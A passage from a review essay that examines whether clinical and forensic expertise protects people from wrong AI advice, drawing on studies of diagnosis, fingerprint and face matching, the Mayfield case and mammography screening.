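Wrong advice misled the more expert group less in three of the four tasks. The exception is the X-ray study, whose ratios are very imprecise because seven people judged only 12 images each. But in all four tasks, the less expert clinicians were better at accepting correct advice. The experts' resistance to wrong advice therefore looks more like a general reluctance to change their minds than a skill at spotting the AI's errors.

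The ECG study shows how this reluctance can leave mistakes uncorrected. Its AI was right 70% of the time, while participants working alone were right 56% of the time. The advice roughly doubled novices' odds of a correct answer and raised experts' odds by about 13%, an improvement too small to distinguish from none. Experts had less room to improve, but they also kept more than three correctable mistakes for each one they corrected, whereas novices corrected about two for each one they kept.

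The bowel study gives the most precise comparison, because its participants made about 12,000 judgements with and without AI. The difference between trainees and specialists on wrong advice (0.28 against 0.20) is probably real but small. Specialists abandoned about one in six of their correct answers after wrong advice, and trainees a little more than one in five. Campagner and colleagues treated the difference as not significant because the two 95% intervals overlap. But two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly, and a direct comparison based on the published intervals gives a p-value of about .03. Campagner and colleagues also warn against generalising, because they did not correct for the many comparisons they made.

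Both groups resisted wrong advice far better than the participants in the otitis study, who abandoned 54% of their correct answers. The timing of the advice may explain part of the gap. In the bowel study, clinicians gave an answer and then saw the same video again with the AI's marks on it. In the otitis study, participants went through all 21 photographs before seeing the AI's advice, and may have forgotten many of their first answers by then.

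*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgement. The researchers expected this among lay people but were surprised to see it so clearly in physicians, who deferred particularly strongly when they read a language model's explanation first. An experienced physician's resistance may therefore depend on having had the chance to form an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation.

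An earlier study, *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2021), used interviews and think-aloud recordings to follow how 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians decided whether to accept diagnostic advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Physicians often made wrong decisions because they failed to monitor their own reasoning or to question how the system had reached its answer. More medical knowledge does not guarantee that a physician will do these things. With only 12 experienced physicians, the study is more useful for explaining how mistakes happen than for comparing how often each group makes them.

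### Training in AI, and learning from results

Training in AI might help if medical experience is not enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

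Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 20). The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but the advice differed in only three. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups did. The effect on physicians who read a wrong recommendation could therefore have been even larger.

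As in the mammogram experiment, part of the difference comes from losing good advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how many physicians would have got the three cases wrong by themselves. It also had no group without the 20-hour course, so it shows only that physicians were still vulnerable after the training, and they might have done even worse without it.

Experience with the AI system itself might also protect physicians, since those who see the results of their decisions should eventually notice when its classifications are wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with 105 physicians, who had 13 years of professional experience on average. The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless,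 because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both, since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. The label led the physicians to overestimate how well the drug worked in the first group.

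The participants' own choices may explain the difference. On average, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how often such patients recovered without the drug. They left about 13 of the other patients untreated, which gave them a much better comparison. By following the AI's labels, they had missed the evidence they needed to correct the AI. In a real clinic, some patients would also have died or stayed ill as a result. Leaving side effects aside, giving the drug to those 13 patients would have produced six or seven more recoveries.

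In a second experiment, the drug had no effect in either group, and physicians failed to realise this. In the first experiment, a physician's general attitude to AI did not predict how strongly the labels affected treatment, which fits the earlier evidence that scepticism about AI offers little protection.

Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among anonymous internet users in 2025. The physician study changed both the participants and the instructions, which now said that an AI had produced the labels. Comparing the two studies therefore cannot show whether physicians were affected more or less than lay people. The disease was also invented, so the physicians had no special knowledge of it. The experiment tested whether medical experience teaches people to learn from evidence in general, and it offers little guidance on how a cardiologist would respond to wrong labels on heart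 patients.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested 42 intermediate and senior physicians on rare bone and joint diseases before and after they used a language model. The difference in benefit between the two levels of seniority was not statistically significant (p = .10), but the authors warn that this does not show the two groups benefited equally.

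### False alarms and misses

Comparing the thresholds of experts and novices requires a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each group. Campagner and colleagues report neither rate by level of expertise. Leroy and colleagues, Rosbach and colleagues and the language-model trial summarise performance with measures that combine different kinds of error.

Dratsch and colleagues examined the direction of the wrong suggestions. When the supposed AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists had an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Both differences from the inexperienced group were significant. Experience therefore seems to protect against one important kind of false alarm, since accepting too high a category can send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

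The score still does not measure how far the threshold moved. Less skilled readers have good reason to defer to the AI more often, and BI-RADS ratings do not correspond directly to yes-or-no decisions. If the correct category is 4, moving from 4 to 5 is an error, but the woman would probably have a biopsy either way. Moving from 3 to 4 changes what happens to her. Counting only moves across the line between 3 and 4, separately for women with and without cancer, would give a threshold for each group of readers.

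Hedman and colleagues report both error rates, but only for all 259 participants together. We can use their figures to calculate the threshold for deciding whether the child has an acute infection and the threshold for deciding whether the eardrum is abnormal at all.

| | Acute infection, without AI | Acute infection, with AI | Any abnormality, without AI | Any abnormality, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
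| Hits | 77% | 86% | 88% | 97% |
| False alarms | 18% | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.65 | 2.07 | 1.61 | 2.46 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.09 | −0.04 | −0.37 | −0.65 |

With the AI, participants needed slightly less evidence to diagnose an acute infection and noticeably less to call an eardrum abnormal. False alarms still became rarer, because the gain in sensitivity more than offset the lower threshold. A lower threshold for calling an eardrum abnormal was also reasonable, as two-thirds of the photographs showed an abnormal one. These results are averages over right and wrong advice and pool 259 people, so they cannot show whether an interface shifted anyone's threshold too far.

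With the AI, the share of normal eardrums that participants wrongly called diseased fell from 34% to 31% among students and from 25% to 19% among the most experienced physicians. The study does not report the share of diseased eardrums that each group called normal, so the fall could reflect better discrimination, a stricter threshold for calling an eardrum diseased, or both. Reporting that share with and without the AI would have made this one of the few medical studies to compare the thresholds of experts and novices.

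An AI can cause clinicians to miss a disease by failing to flag it. Before current AI systems, many radiologists used software that placed prompts on suspicious areas of a mammogram. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without such prompts. They grouped the professionals by how well each distinguished women with cancer from women without it, which is a better measure of expertise than years of practice.

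For the 44 less discriminating readers, the software's prompts raised the detection rate on 45 relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most discriminating readers, they lowered the detection rate on 15 relatively difficult cancers by 14.5 points (95% interval 3 to 26). The best readers were presumably the most able to find these cancers without help, so their detection rate could fall the furthest if they took the lack of a prompt as a sign that no cancer was there.

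The result is tentative because it comes from six people and an exploratory analysis that sorted readers and cancers after the fact. Some readers may have landed in the top group through luck, and would then have done worse in any second reading. Because the analysis covered only women who had cancer, it cannot show whether the best readers had raised their thresholds on unmarked areas or had searched them less carefully. A higher threshold would also have reduced their false alarms on healthy women, but a less careful search might not have.

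## Forensic examiners: ranked lists, face matching and case information

Forensic examiners use search software every day, and their mistakes can send innocent people to prison. Unlike most participants in the experiments described so far, they can call a comparison inconclusive when they find the evidence too weak. An interface can therefore change what examiners report without causing any false matches.

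### From a ranked list to a conclusion

A fingerprint search begins with a mark from a crime scene, called a latent print, which is often smudged or incomplete. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) extracts the mark's distinctive features, compares them with millions of stored prints and returns a ranked list of the most similar ones, with a score for each. It does not determine whether any of them matches.

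An examiner then compares the mark with the candidates. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* (Aggadi, Coon and Busey, 2025) describes three conclusions that American examiners commonly use. "Identification" means the examiner would not expect to see the same arrangement of details in a print from another source. "Exclusion" means the chance of a common source is negligible, and "inconclusive" covers everything in between. No national standard sets how much agreement an identification requires, so examiners develop personal thresholds through training, casework and checks by colleagues.

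Examiners who can answer "exclusion", "inconclusive" or "identification" need two thresholds, a lower one between "exclusion" and "inconclusive" and an upper one between "inconclusive" and "identification". An interface could move either threshold alone. Researchers who count "inconclusive" as a failure to identify measure only the upper one.

A search of a large fingerprint database, like a face search, turns up convincing lookalikes, which *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* calls "close non-matches". This gives examiners a reason to raise that upper threshold. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability of Subsequent Examiner Conclusions*, found no guidance on doing this from the profession's main bodies or from dozens of laboratories, although a very similar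 print from a database search had contributed to the FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield.

### Moving the true match up and down the list

In a study published in 2012, Dror and Wertheim tested how the list itself affects examiners. They added 160 marks of medium or low quality to the normal casework of 23 qualified examiners, 11 of whom held their profession's main certification. The examiners did not know about the test, so they had no reason to be unusually careful.

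Each mark came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. About half of the lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. Different examiners saw the same matching print in different positions. Examiners had to judge every candidate, even after finding a match. In all, they worked through 3,680 lists and made 55,200 comparisons.

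The table shows how often they failed to identify the true match, by calling it either inconclusive or an exclusion.

| Position of the true match | Missed, lists of 10 | Missed, lists of 20 | Missed, all lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 25.8% | 26.6% | 26.2% |
| 2nd or 3rd | 30.9% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| 8th or 15th | 30.3% | 32.2% | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 23.7% | 29.0% | 26.3% |

Position had no reliable effect on these misses (p = .336), and the rates at the top and bottom were almost identical. But with roughly 458 true matches in each position, the real difference could plausibly be as much as about six percentage points in either direction, so the experiment could have failed to detect a modest effect.

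Examiners spent significantly longer on the matching print when it was at the top of the list than when the same print was lower down. They missed more matches when they worked quickly, and position had a larger effect on misses in quick comparisons (p = .007). If the times in the published model are in seconds, the model predicts that an examiner who spends 20 seconds on the matching print will miss it 42% of the time at the top of the list and 55% of the time further down. The predicted difference disappears at about 130 seconds.

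Examiners spent less time on matches lower in the list, but misses did not reliably increase overall. Dror and Wertheim conclude that the shorter comparisons cause examiners to miss more matches. However, an examiner who wrongly dismisses a print stops looking at it, so the mistake may be what shortens the comparison.

### False matches near the top

The examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate on the list. The high rank may have made them more inclined to see a match, but these candidates were also the easiest to mistake for the right one because the algorithm ranks prints by similarity.

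Dror and Wertheim argue that similarity can't be the whole explanation, because some of these errors occurred on lists that also contained the true match, but this evidence is thin. In 37 of the 49 cases, the examiner had recorded more than one identification on the same list, although only one candidate could match, probably through a slip with the mouse. Leaving those cases out removes every false identification from the 20-candidate lists that contained the true match. On the 10-candidate lists that contained it, the remaining errors were all near the top, but there were too few for a significant result (p = .10).

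A follow-up experiment with new prints separated rank from similarity by putting some lists in random order. False identifications still clustered near the top, and on lists of 10 they were more common when the order was random. This is better evidence that rank itself matters, but it comes from only 31 errors, and the analysis pooled shuffled and ordinary lists.

Dror and Wertheim conclude that examiners were affected by the ranking but not, or not as much, by the scores, but the contrast is less clear than this suggests. Their conclusion about the scores relies on a test in which they widened the gaps between scores, which had no reliable overall effect on misses. Examiners could still see the scores in that test. In the follow-up experiment, examiners missed fewer of the matches that had high scores, perhaps partly because clearer prints score higher. In a final experiment that varied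 both rank and scores, examiners looked longer at candidates with higher scores, while the position of the true match had no significant effect on misses (p = .884) or viewing time (p = .299).

False identifications were too rare in the main experiment to give a reliable evidence threshold for each position. Over all positions, examiners identified 72.6% of the true matches and wrongly identified 0.09% of the other prints, which gives a very strict threshold of about 1.26. Excluding the 37 probable slips raises it to about 1.46. The choice of how to count errors therefore changes the threshold by 0.2, as much as a plain recommendation did in Benk and Miller's word puzzles.

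The experiments also had no novice group. They show that a ranked list can affect how qualified examiners work, but not whether it affects them less than it affects novices.

Examiners' thresholds can also shift at an earlier stage, when they decide whether a mark is good enough to compare. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability for Identification Judgments*, found that examiners were more likely to call a mark suitable, even a highly unsuitable one, when they saw it beside a non-matching print than when they saw it alone. A print from someone else's finger has no bearing on the quality of the mark, so this shift looks like a bias caused by presentation.

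### Years in the job and tested skill

Research on faces does compare professionals with the public. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested two kinds of staff at the Australian Passport Office. Passport officers check applications, partly by looking through lists of similar faces for applicants who already hold a passport under another name. A smaller group of specialist facial examiners investigates suspicious cases.

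Participants saw an applicant's photograph above eight faces that commercial software had picked from a database of more than a million passport photographs. They had 18 seconds to select the matching face or decide that none matched. Half of the 180 lists contained a match. The researchers shuffled the faces, so the test measured how well people could tell apart lookalikes found by the software, not how they responded to its ranking.

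| | Untrained people | Passport officers | Facial examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 | 24 | 7 |
| Correct answers | 47.6% | 48.1% | 69.1% |
| Threshold (c) | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0.06 |

The passport officers did no better than untrained people, although officers at that office checked about 60 such lists a day and those tested had worked there for an average of eight years. The facial examiners scored about 20 percentage points higher, although they had worked at the office for an average of only four years. Two of them had long experience elsewhere. Length of service did not predict accuracy in either group, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

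Passport officers may learn little from this practice because they rarely find out whether they were right. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer who checks 60 lists a day would see a fraudulent one about once every seven working days, and might never hear about the ones they missed. The examiners receive more training and spend more of their time comparing faces, and they may get more feedback by working together. Some may also have had more natural ability. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

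The passport officers were therefore experts at this task only by job title. If an AI system influenced them as much as it influenced students, that would be little evidence about whether skill protects against such influence.

White and colleagues found no significant difference in threshold between the three groups, but with only seven examiners, this is weak evidence that the thresholds were the same. The examiners' threshold was 0.15 higher than that of the untrained people, with a 95% interval for the difference from about −0.16 to 0.46. The pattern of errors is more informative. When the match was on the list, examiners were less likely to pick the wrong face but about as likely to say there was no match. A stricter threshold would normally have made them wrongly say this more often, so their advantage seems to come mainly from better discrimination.

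Everyone in this test saw lists from the algorithm, so it does not show how the lists affected anyone's judgement. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, varied the number of faces on the list. With 100 faces, both inexperienced and experienced reviewers had fewer hits and more false alarms than with shorter lists. A change in the threshold for declaring a match would have moved both rates in the same direction, so long lists seem to reduce sensitivity. Experience did not prevent this, but it is hard to tell whether experience reduced the effect because the two groups took part in separate experiments.

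### Experts' thresholds before any AI is involved

Fingerprint examiners and novices can start from very different thresholds for declaring a match. In an experiment without AI, 44 examiners and 44 novices of similar age, gender and education judged difficult pairs of prints from real case files. Half of the pairs matched. The examiners worked under time limits and without their usual tools, so the error rates do not describe normal casework. The last two rows are calculated from the groups' overall rates.

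| | Fingerprint examiners | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| True matches accepted | 77% | 70% |
| False matches accepted | 12% | 52% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.91 | 0.47 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.22 | −0.29 |

The novices found almost as many true matches as the examiners, but only because they said "same" more readily; the examiners' threshold for saying it was about 0.5 higher. If both groups had used an AI system and researchers had compared their thresholds only afterwards, the examiners would have seemed to resist its influence, even if it had shifted both groups' thresholds equally.

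The size of the experts' advantage also depends on the task. In *Beyond minutiae*, participants had to match fragments of fingerprints using cues such as the overall flow of the ridges. Examiners were right 35.8% of the time and novices 30.5%, a statistically significant gap but a far smaller one than on whole prints.

Facial examiners and super-recognisers reach similar accuracy but have different thresholds for deciding that two faces match. In 2018, 16 forensic facial examiners and 37 super-recognisers took a European proficiency test with 20 pairs of faces. On a measure of accuracy that does not depend on the threshold, examiners scored 91% and super-recognisers 88%, which was not a significant difference. But the examiners' threshold was close to neutral, at −0.10, while the super-recognisers' was −1.08, a strong bias towards answering "same person".

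Some lean towards answering "same person" was reasonable, because 13 of the 20 pairs showed the same person. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold for someone with the super-recognisers' skill would be about −0.4. Their actual threshold was much lower, though the estimate is rough because only seven pairs showed different people. Nearly a third of their errors were confident "same person" answers to pictures of different people, an error that no examiner made. Examiners answered "inconclusive" about 9% of the time, while super-recognisers almost never did.

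Police work alone does not seem to produce this caution, since the police super-recognisers leaned further towards "same person" than those from the general public. The examiners may have learned it in training, or it may depend on having enough time. The examiners spent an average of nearly nine hours on the 20 pairs, compared with about one hour for the super-recognisers.

The label "super-recogniser" can be unreliable. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, people's scores on a well-known face memory test did not predict their accuracy. The researchers concluded that high scorers are not always experts, which makes it hard to tell how expertise and bias interact.

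"Inconclusive" answers complicate the comparison in a larger test. In *A forensic facial examiner and professional team advantage for masked face identification*, Noyes, Moreton and colleagues (2025) gave 61 facial examiners, 39 professional teams and 84 members of the public 20 pairs of faces, with one face in each pair partly hidden by a mask. Participants could answer "no support" if the evidence favoured neither conclusion. Counting "no support" first as a "no" and then as a "yes" gives estimates of both thresholds from the published averages.

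| | Public | Examiners | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on pairs showing the same person | 37.6% | 17.7% | 7.7% |
| Wrong on pairs showing different people | 40.6% | 15.1% | 10.8% |
| Threshold for saying "same" | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Threshold for no longer saying "different" | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.35 |

The professionals needed slightly more evidence than the public to say "same", and the teams also needed more evidence to say "different". Both groups of professionals had a wider range than the public in which they declined to decide. An AI system could narrow that range by turning "no support" answers into "same" or "different". A study that allowed only yes-or-no answers would not detect this change.

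Noyes and colleagues also calculated which point on the answer scale best separated each person's correct and incorrect answers, and found no reliable difference between the groups. That point is the cutoff each person should have used, so the analysis does not measure how much evidence they actually required.

Thresholds also vary among examiners who do the same job. Aggadi and colleagues showed 56 working fingerprint examiners pairs of matching prints that were hard to judge. Examiners who reported more stress, or a stronger need for definite answers, made more identifications. Because every pair matched, some of those who made more identifications may have been better at seeing the match rather than satisfied with weaker evidence. Earlier studies had found no link between examiners' thresholds and their education, training or experience.

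The instructions are also relevant to AI, because Aggadi and colleagues told all the examiners that each comparison print was the top result of a search through a million records. That may have lowered everyone's threshold for declaring a match, or raised it among those who worry about close non-matches. Giving half of the examiners no information about rank would have shown which of these happened.

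### Recent tests of people and face recognition software

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare forensic examiners with novices on how much an AI system shifts their evidence threshold. Noyes and colleagues tested six face recognition algorithms on the masked faces, and three made no errors, but the examiners never saw the algorithms' answers.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, studied whether people can catch the mistakes of current commercial systems. They showed 801 untrained volunteers some true matches and pairs of different people that four algorithms had wrongly matched. The volunteers caught some of the errors, but they did worse on errors that the algorithms still made at stricter security settings. Their performance also varied with which algorithm had made the error.

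An examiner should give less weight to an algorithm that shares their mistakes. In the 2018 proficiency test, examiners and algorithms seemed to make different mistakes. Among pairs of different people, those that ten open-source algorithms rated most similar tended to look less alike to the examiners. That result rests on seven pairs, though, and Edakoth and colleagues' larger experiment suggests that the false matches a strict commercial system accepts are also hard for people.

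Edakoth and colleagues tested volunteers rather than professionals and did not tell them what the algorithm had decided, so their experiment measures how well people spot the errors, not how they respond to a recommendation. Professionals might respond differently, partly because they use these systems so often. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that novices trusted automation more after working with a face recognition aid, and suggests that regular users may trust it even more. If so, greater skill and greater trust would move an examiner's threshold in opposite directions.

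### When the verdict comes from a colleague

In the closest available comparison, the recommendation comes from another person instead of an AI. A second fingerprint examiner often checks the first one's conclusion and may know what it was. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, tested whether this knowledge influences the second examiner.

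Langenburg and colleagues gave 43 fingerprint specialists the same six comparisons. Fifteen saw only the prints. Twelve also saw conclusions that supposedly came from a trained examiner. Sixteen saw conclusions attributed to an internationally known expert, along with an official report from what they believed was a real case. The researchers later ran a similar experiment on 86 medical students with no fingerprint training.

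Specialists who saw someone else's conclusions made 4 errors and novices made 46, but there were more novices. The 28 specialists made 168 comparisons, so their error rate was about 2%. The novices' error rate was about 13% if two-thirds of them saw the misleading information. Novices are worse at comparing fingerprints, so some of that gap would exist without any outside influence.

Novices tended to follow the conclusion they had seen, especially when it was wrong, but the specialists did not. Langenburg and colleagues found that specialists who saw a conclusion gave fewer definite answers and made fewer errors than those who saw only the prints. They were also more reluctant to declare that two prints came from the same finger.

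The specialists were better protected against following wrong advice, but their thresholds still moved. Becoming stricter can also do harm, because an examiner who answers "inconclusive" may fail to identify a guilty person. The specialists may also have suspected a trick, since they were comparing six pairs for researchers rather than doing their normal casework. Dror and Wertheim hid their experiment in routine work to avoid this problem.

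However, experts do not always resist suggestion. Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) gave fingerprint experts pairs of prints that the same experts had previously identified as matches, with information suggesting that the prints did not match. Most reversed their earlier decisions. Experts moved away from identification in both this experiment and Langenburg and colleagues'. Dror and colleagues pushed them in that direction, whereas Langenburg and colleagues' specialists became more cautious after seeing another examiner's conclusions.

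An AI's "match" could therefore make some examiners more willing to identify a suspect and others more hesitant. If the two reactions were about equally strong, the average threshold would stay the same and experts would appear immune. To detect these opposing effects, researchers would have to measure each examiner's threshold with and without the AI, using enough difficult non-matches to produce some false alarms.

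## What systems in service show about experienced users

Most of the experiments described so far gave people a short time with an unfamiliar system. Records from hospitals and police laboratories cover professionals who have used a system for months or years, working on cases with real consequences and with the system's actual error rate.

But these records seldom isolate the effect of the interface. A clinic's patients and workload may change at the same time as its software, and staff may choose which cases to use it on. The records also don't include complete novices, because untrained people aren't allowed to screen women for cancer, so the nearest comparison is with doctors in training. Some errors, such as an examiner accepting a false match, may also never be discovered.

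### The Mayfield fingerprint

One false fingerprint match came to light because a foreign police force found the person who had left the print. The Office of the Inspector General of the US Department of Justice reconstructed the case in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent images to the FBI through Interpol. Terry Green, a supervisor with long experience of computer searches, marked seven features on one of the prints and searched three databases. Each search returned up to 20 candidates with similarity scores. Green found no match on two of the lists, but the fourth-ranked candidate on the third looked right. Michael Wieners, who headed one of the FBI laboratory's fingerprint units, agreed. Green then stopped without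 comparing the remaining candidates, which was normal practice. The fourth-ranked candidate was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose fingerprints were on file from an arrest as a teenager.

FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every identification. Wieners chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience, who knew that a colleague had already declared a match. Massey confirmed it on 19 March. Two other examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences as well as similarities, but neither had time for a full comparison.

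The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance. On 13 April Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative, but two days later the FBI's examiners said they were "absolutely confident". Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May a court-appointed expert, whom Mayfield's lawyers had selected, agreed with the FBI. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The FBI withdrew its identification and apologised. Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, according to a follow-up by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General.

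The investigators concluded that an unusual resemblance between Mayfield's and Daoud's prints had misled all four experts. Fingerprint examiners look for points where a ridge ends or splits, and ten of the points that linked the print to Mayfield also fitted Daoud. The resemblance then led to mistakes in method. After Green found ten similar points, he began to see others in the blurred print that he had taken from Mayfield's clear one, which the investigators call circular reasoning. Five of the 15 points he charted did not exist on Daoud's finger, and none of those five was among the seven he had marked before the search. The examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores, and they explained away a whole corner of the print that did not fit Mayfield by assuming it came from a separate touch.

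The automated search contributed by finding the resemblance. It searched the fingerprints of more than 47 million people, but Daoud was not among them, so it could return only wrong candidates, including those with the prints most similar to his. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General describes this as a particular hazard of such searches. A member of the profession's certification board told its investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years, and that all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. We cannot work out the added risk from these figures without also knowing how many correct identifications began with a search.

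The investigators rejected another explanation, that the examiners had put too much faith in the search. The computer had returned 20 candidates and ranked Mayfield only fourth, and Green had searched at least seven other prints from the case without declaring a match. Some members of an international panel the FBI had convened disagreed. They thought the power of the search and the pressure of a famous case had together led Green to expect a match.

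The investigators' evidence shows that Green did not accept whatever the computer offered, but the list may still have lowered his threshold for declaring a match. With a slightly lower threshold, he would still have found no match in most searches, and the change would have mattered only for a print as close as Mayfield's. Dror and Wertheim's later experiment makes it plausible that the list had some influence, because false identifications in that experiment clustered near the top of the list.

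However, a stricter threshold might not have protected Mayfield. Some countries, including Spain, have required 12 matching points, and the FBI's examiners believed they had at least 15, partly because they had reasoned circularly.

The investigators also found no compelling evidence that knowing Green's conclusion had biased Massey, partly because the independent expert, Kenneth Moses, had reached the same conclusion without being under pressure to support a colleague. But Moses also knew what the FBI had decided, and he later described the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Massey and Moses may both have erred because they knew the earlier conclusion.

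Expertise seems to have made the error harder to correct. The investigators found that the laboratory was too confident in its examiners to take the Spanish result seriously. Since making the identification, the examiners had also learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. The investigators believe this made the examiners less willing to reconsider.

The FBI's check also failed, although a very experienced examiner carried it out and it took up to three days, compared with four minutes in the Robert Williams case. Both cases are known only because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often such checks fail or whether novices would have done worse.

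### Mammograms with and without computer marks

Hospital records include correct readings as well as errors, so they can be used to calculate error rates. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) analysed 625,625 mammograms that 271 American radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The software was the older kind that places prompts, which Povyakalo and colleagues also studied. Cancer registries recorded which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.

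Of these radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with the software and some without it. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| | All radiologists, with software | All radiologists, without | Same 107 radiologists, with software | Same 107 radiologists, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 85.3% | 87.3% | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 8.4% | 8.6% | 9.3% | 10.4% |
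| Sensitivity (d') | 2.43 | 2.51 | 2.29 | 2.52 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The software did not improve accuracy, and the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without it detected fewer cancers when using it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.97). They also seem to have become stricter about what they called suspicious, but the evidence for this is mostly the missed cancers, since the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. The radiologists could also have missed cancers because they searched unmarked areas less carefully, as may have happened with Povyakalo and colleagues' best readers.

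The finding rests on few cancers. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without the software. If cancer was as common in those mammograms as in the others read without it, they included about 225 cancers, and the gap between the two detection rates amounts to about 14 cancers. The radiologists also used the software at some sites and not at others, so the sites may have differed in other ways. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this comparison. They could not account for the radiologists' experience, so their study does not show whether more experienced radiologists did better.

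An earlier test had very different results. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists judged 120 sets of mammograms, about a quarter of them from women who had cancers that earlier screening had not detected. With the software, the radiologists recalled 42% of the women with cancer instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. These rates imply that sensitivity (d′) stayed at about 0.5 while the decision threshold (c) fell from 0.71 to 0.45. All 19 radiologists recalled more women when they used the software.

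The radiologists in Lehman and colleagues' study recalled no more women with the software than without it, possibly because they had learned to ignore most of its marks. Lehman and colleagues estimate that, even on an optimistic view of the software, it would make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for every additional cancer it helped a radiologist find. A short test with many cancers would not show whether radiologists stop responding after seeing that many false marks. But the software and the images also differed between the two studies, and Lehman and colleagues cite a review of ten screening studies in which such software did increase recalls. The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that long exposure can change how experts respond to an interface.

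### Screening with current AI

Current AI has done better in the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. It detected 80.5% of cancers, while standard reading detected 73.8%. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received an all-clear.

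These figures give a sensitivity (d') of about 3.03 with AI and 2.81 without, and a threshold of about 0.66 with AI and 0.77 without. The slightly lower threshold with AI did not increase false alarms because discrimination was better. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the standard group. In the full trial, a recalled woman was more likely to have cancer if she was in the AI group.

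These numbers describe a whole screening process, so they cannot show how the AI affected a particular radiologist's threshold. The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, so the trial changed how much they read as well as what they saw on screen. None of the figures separates experienced radiologists from less experienced ones.

### Whether expertise lasts

Sutton and colleagues predicted that experts who rely on a system will lose skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this loss at four Polish clinics that in late 2021 began using AI to find polyps. The clinics then used the AI on some dates and not on others, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

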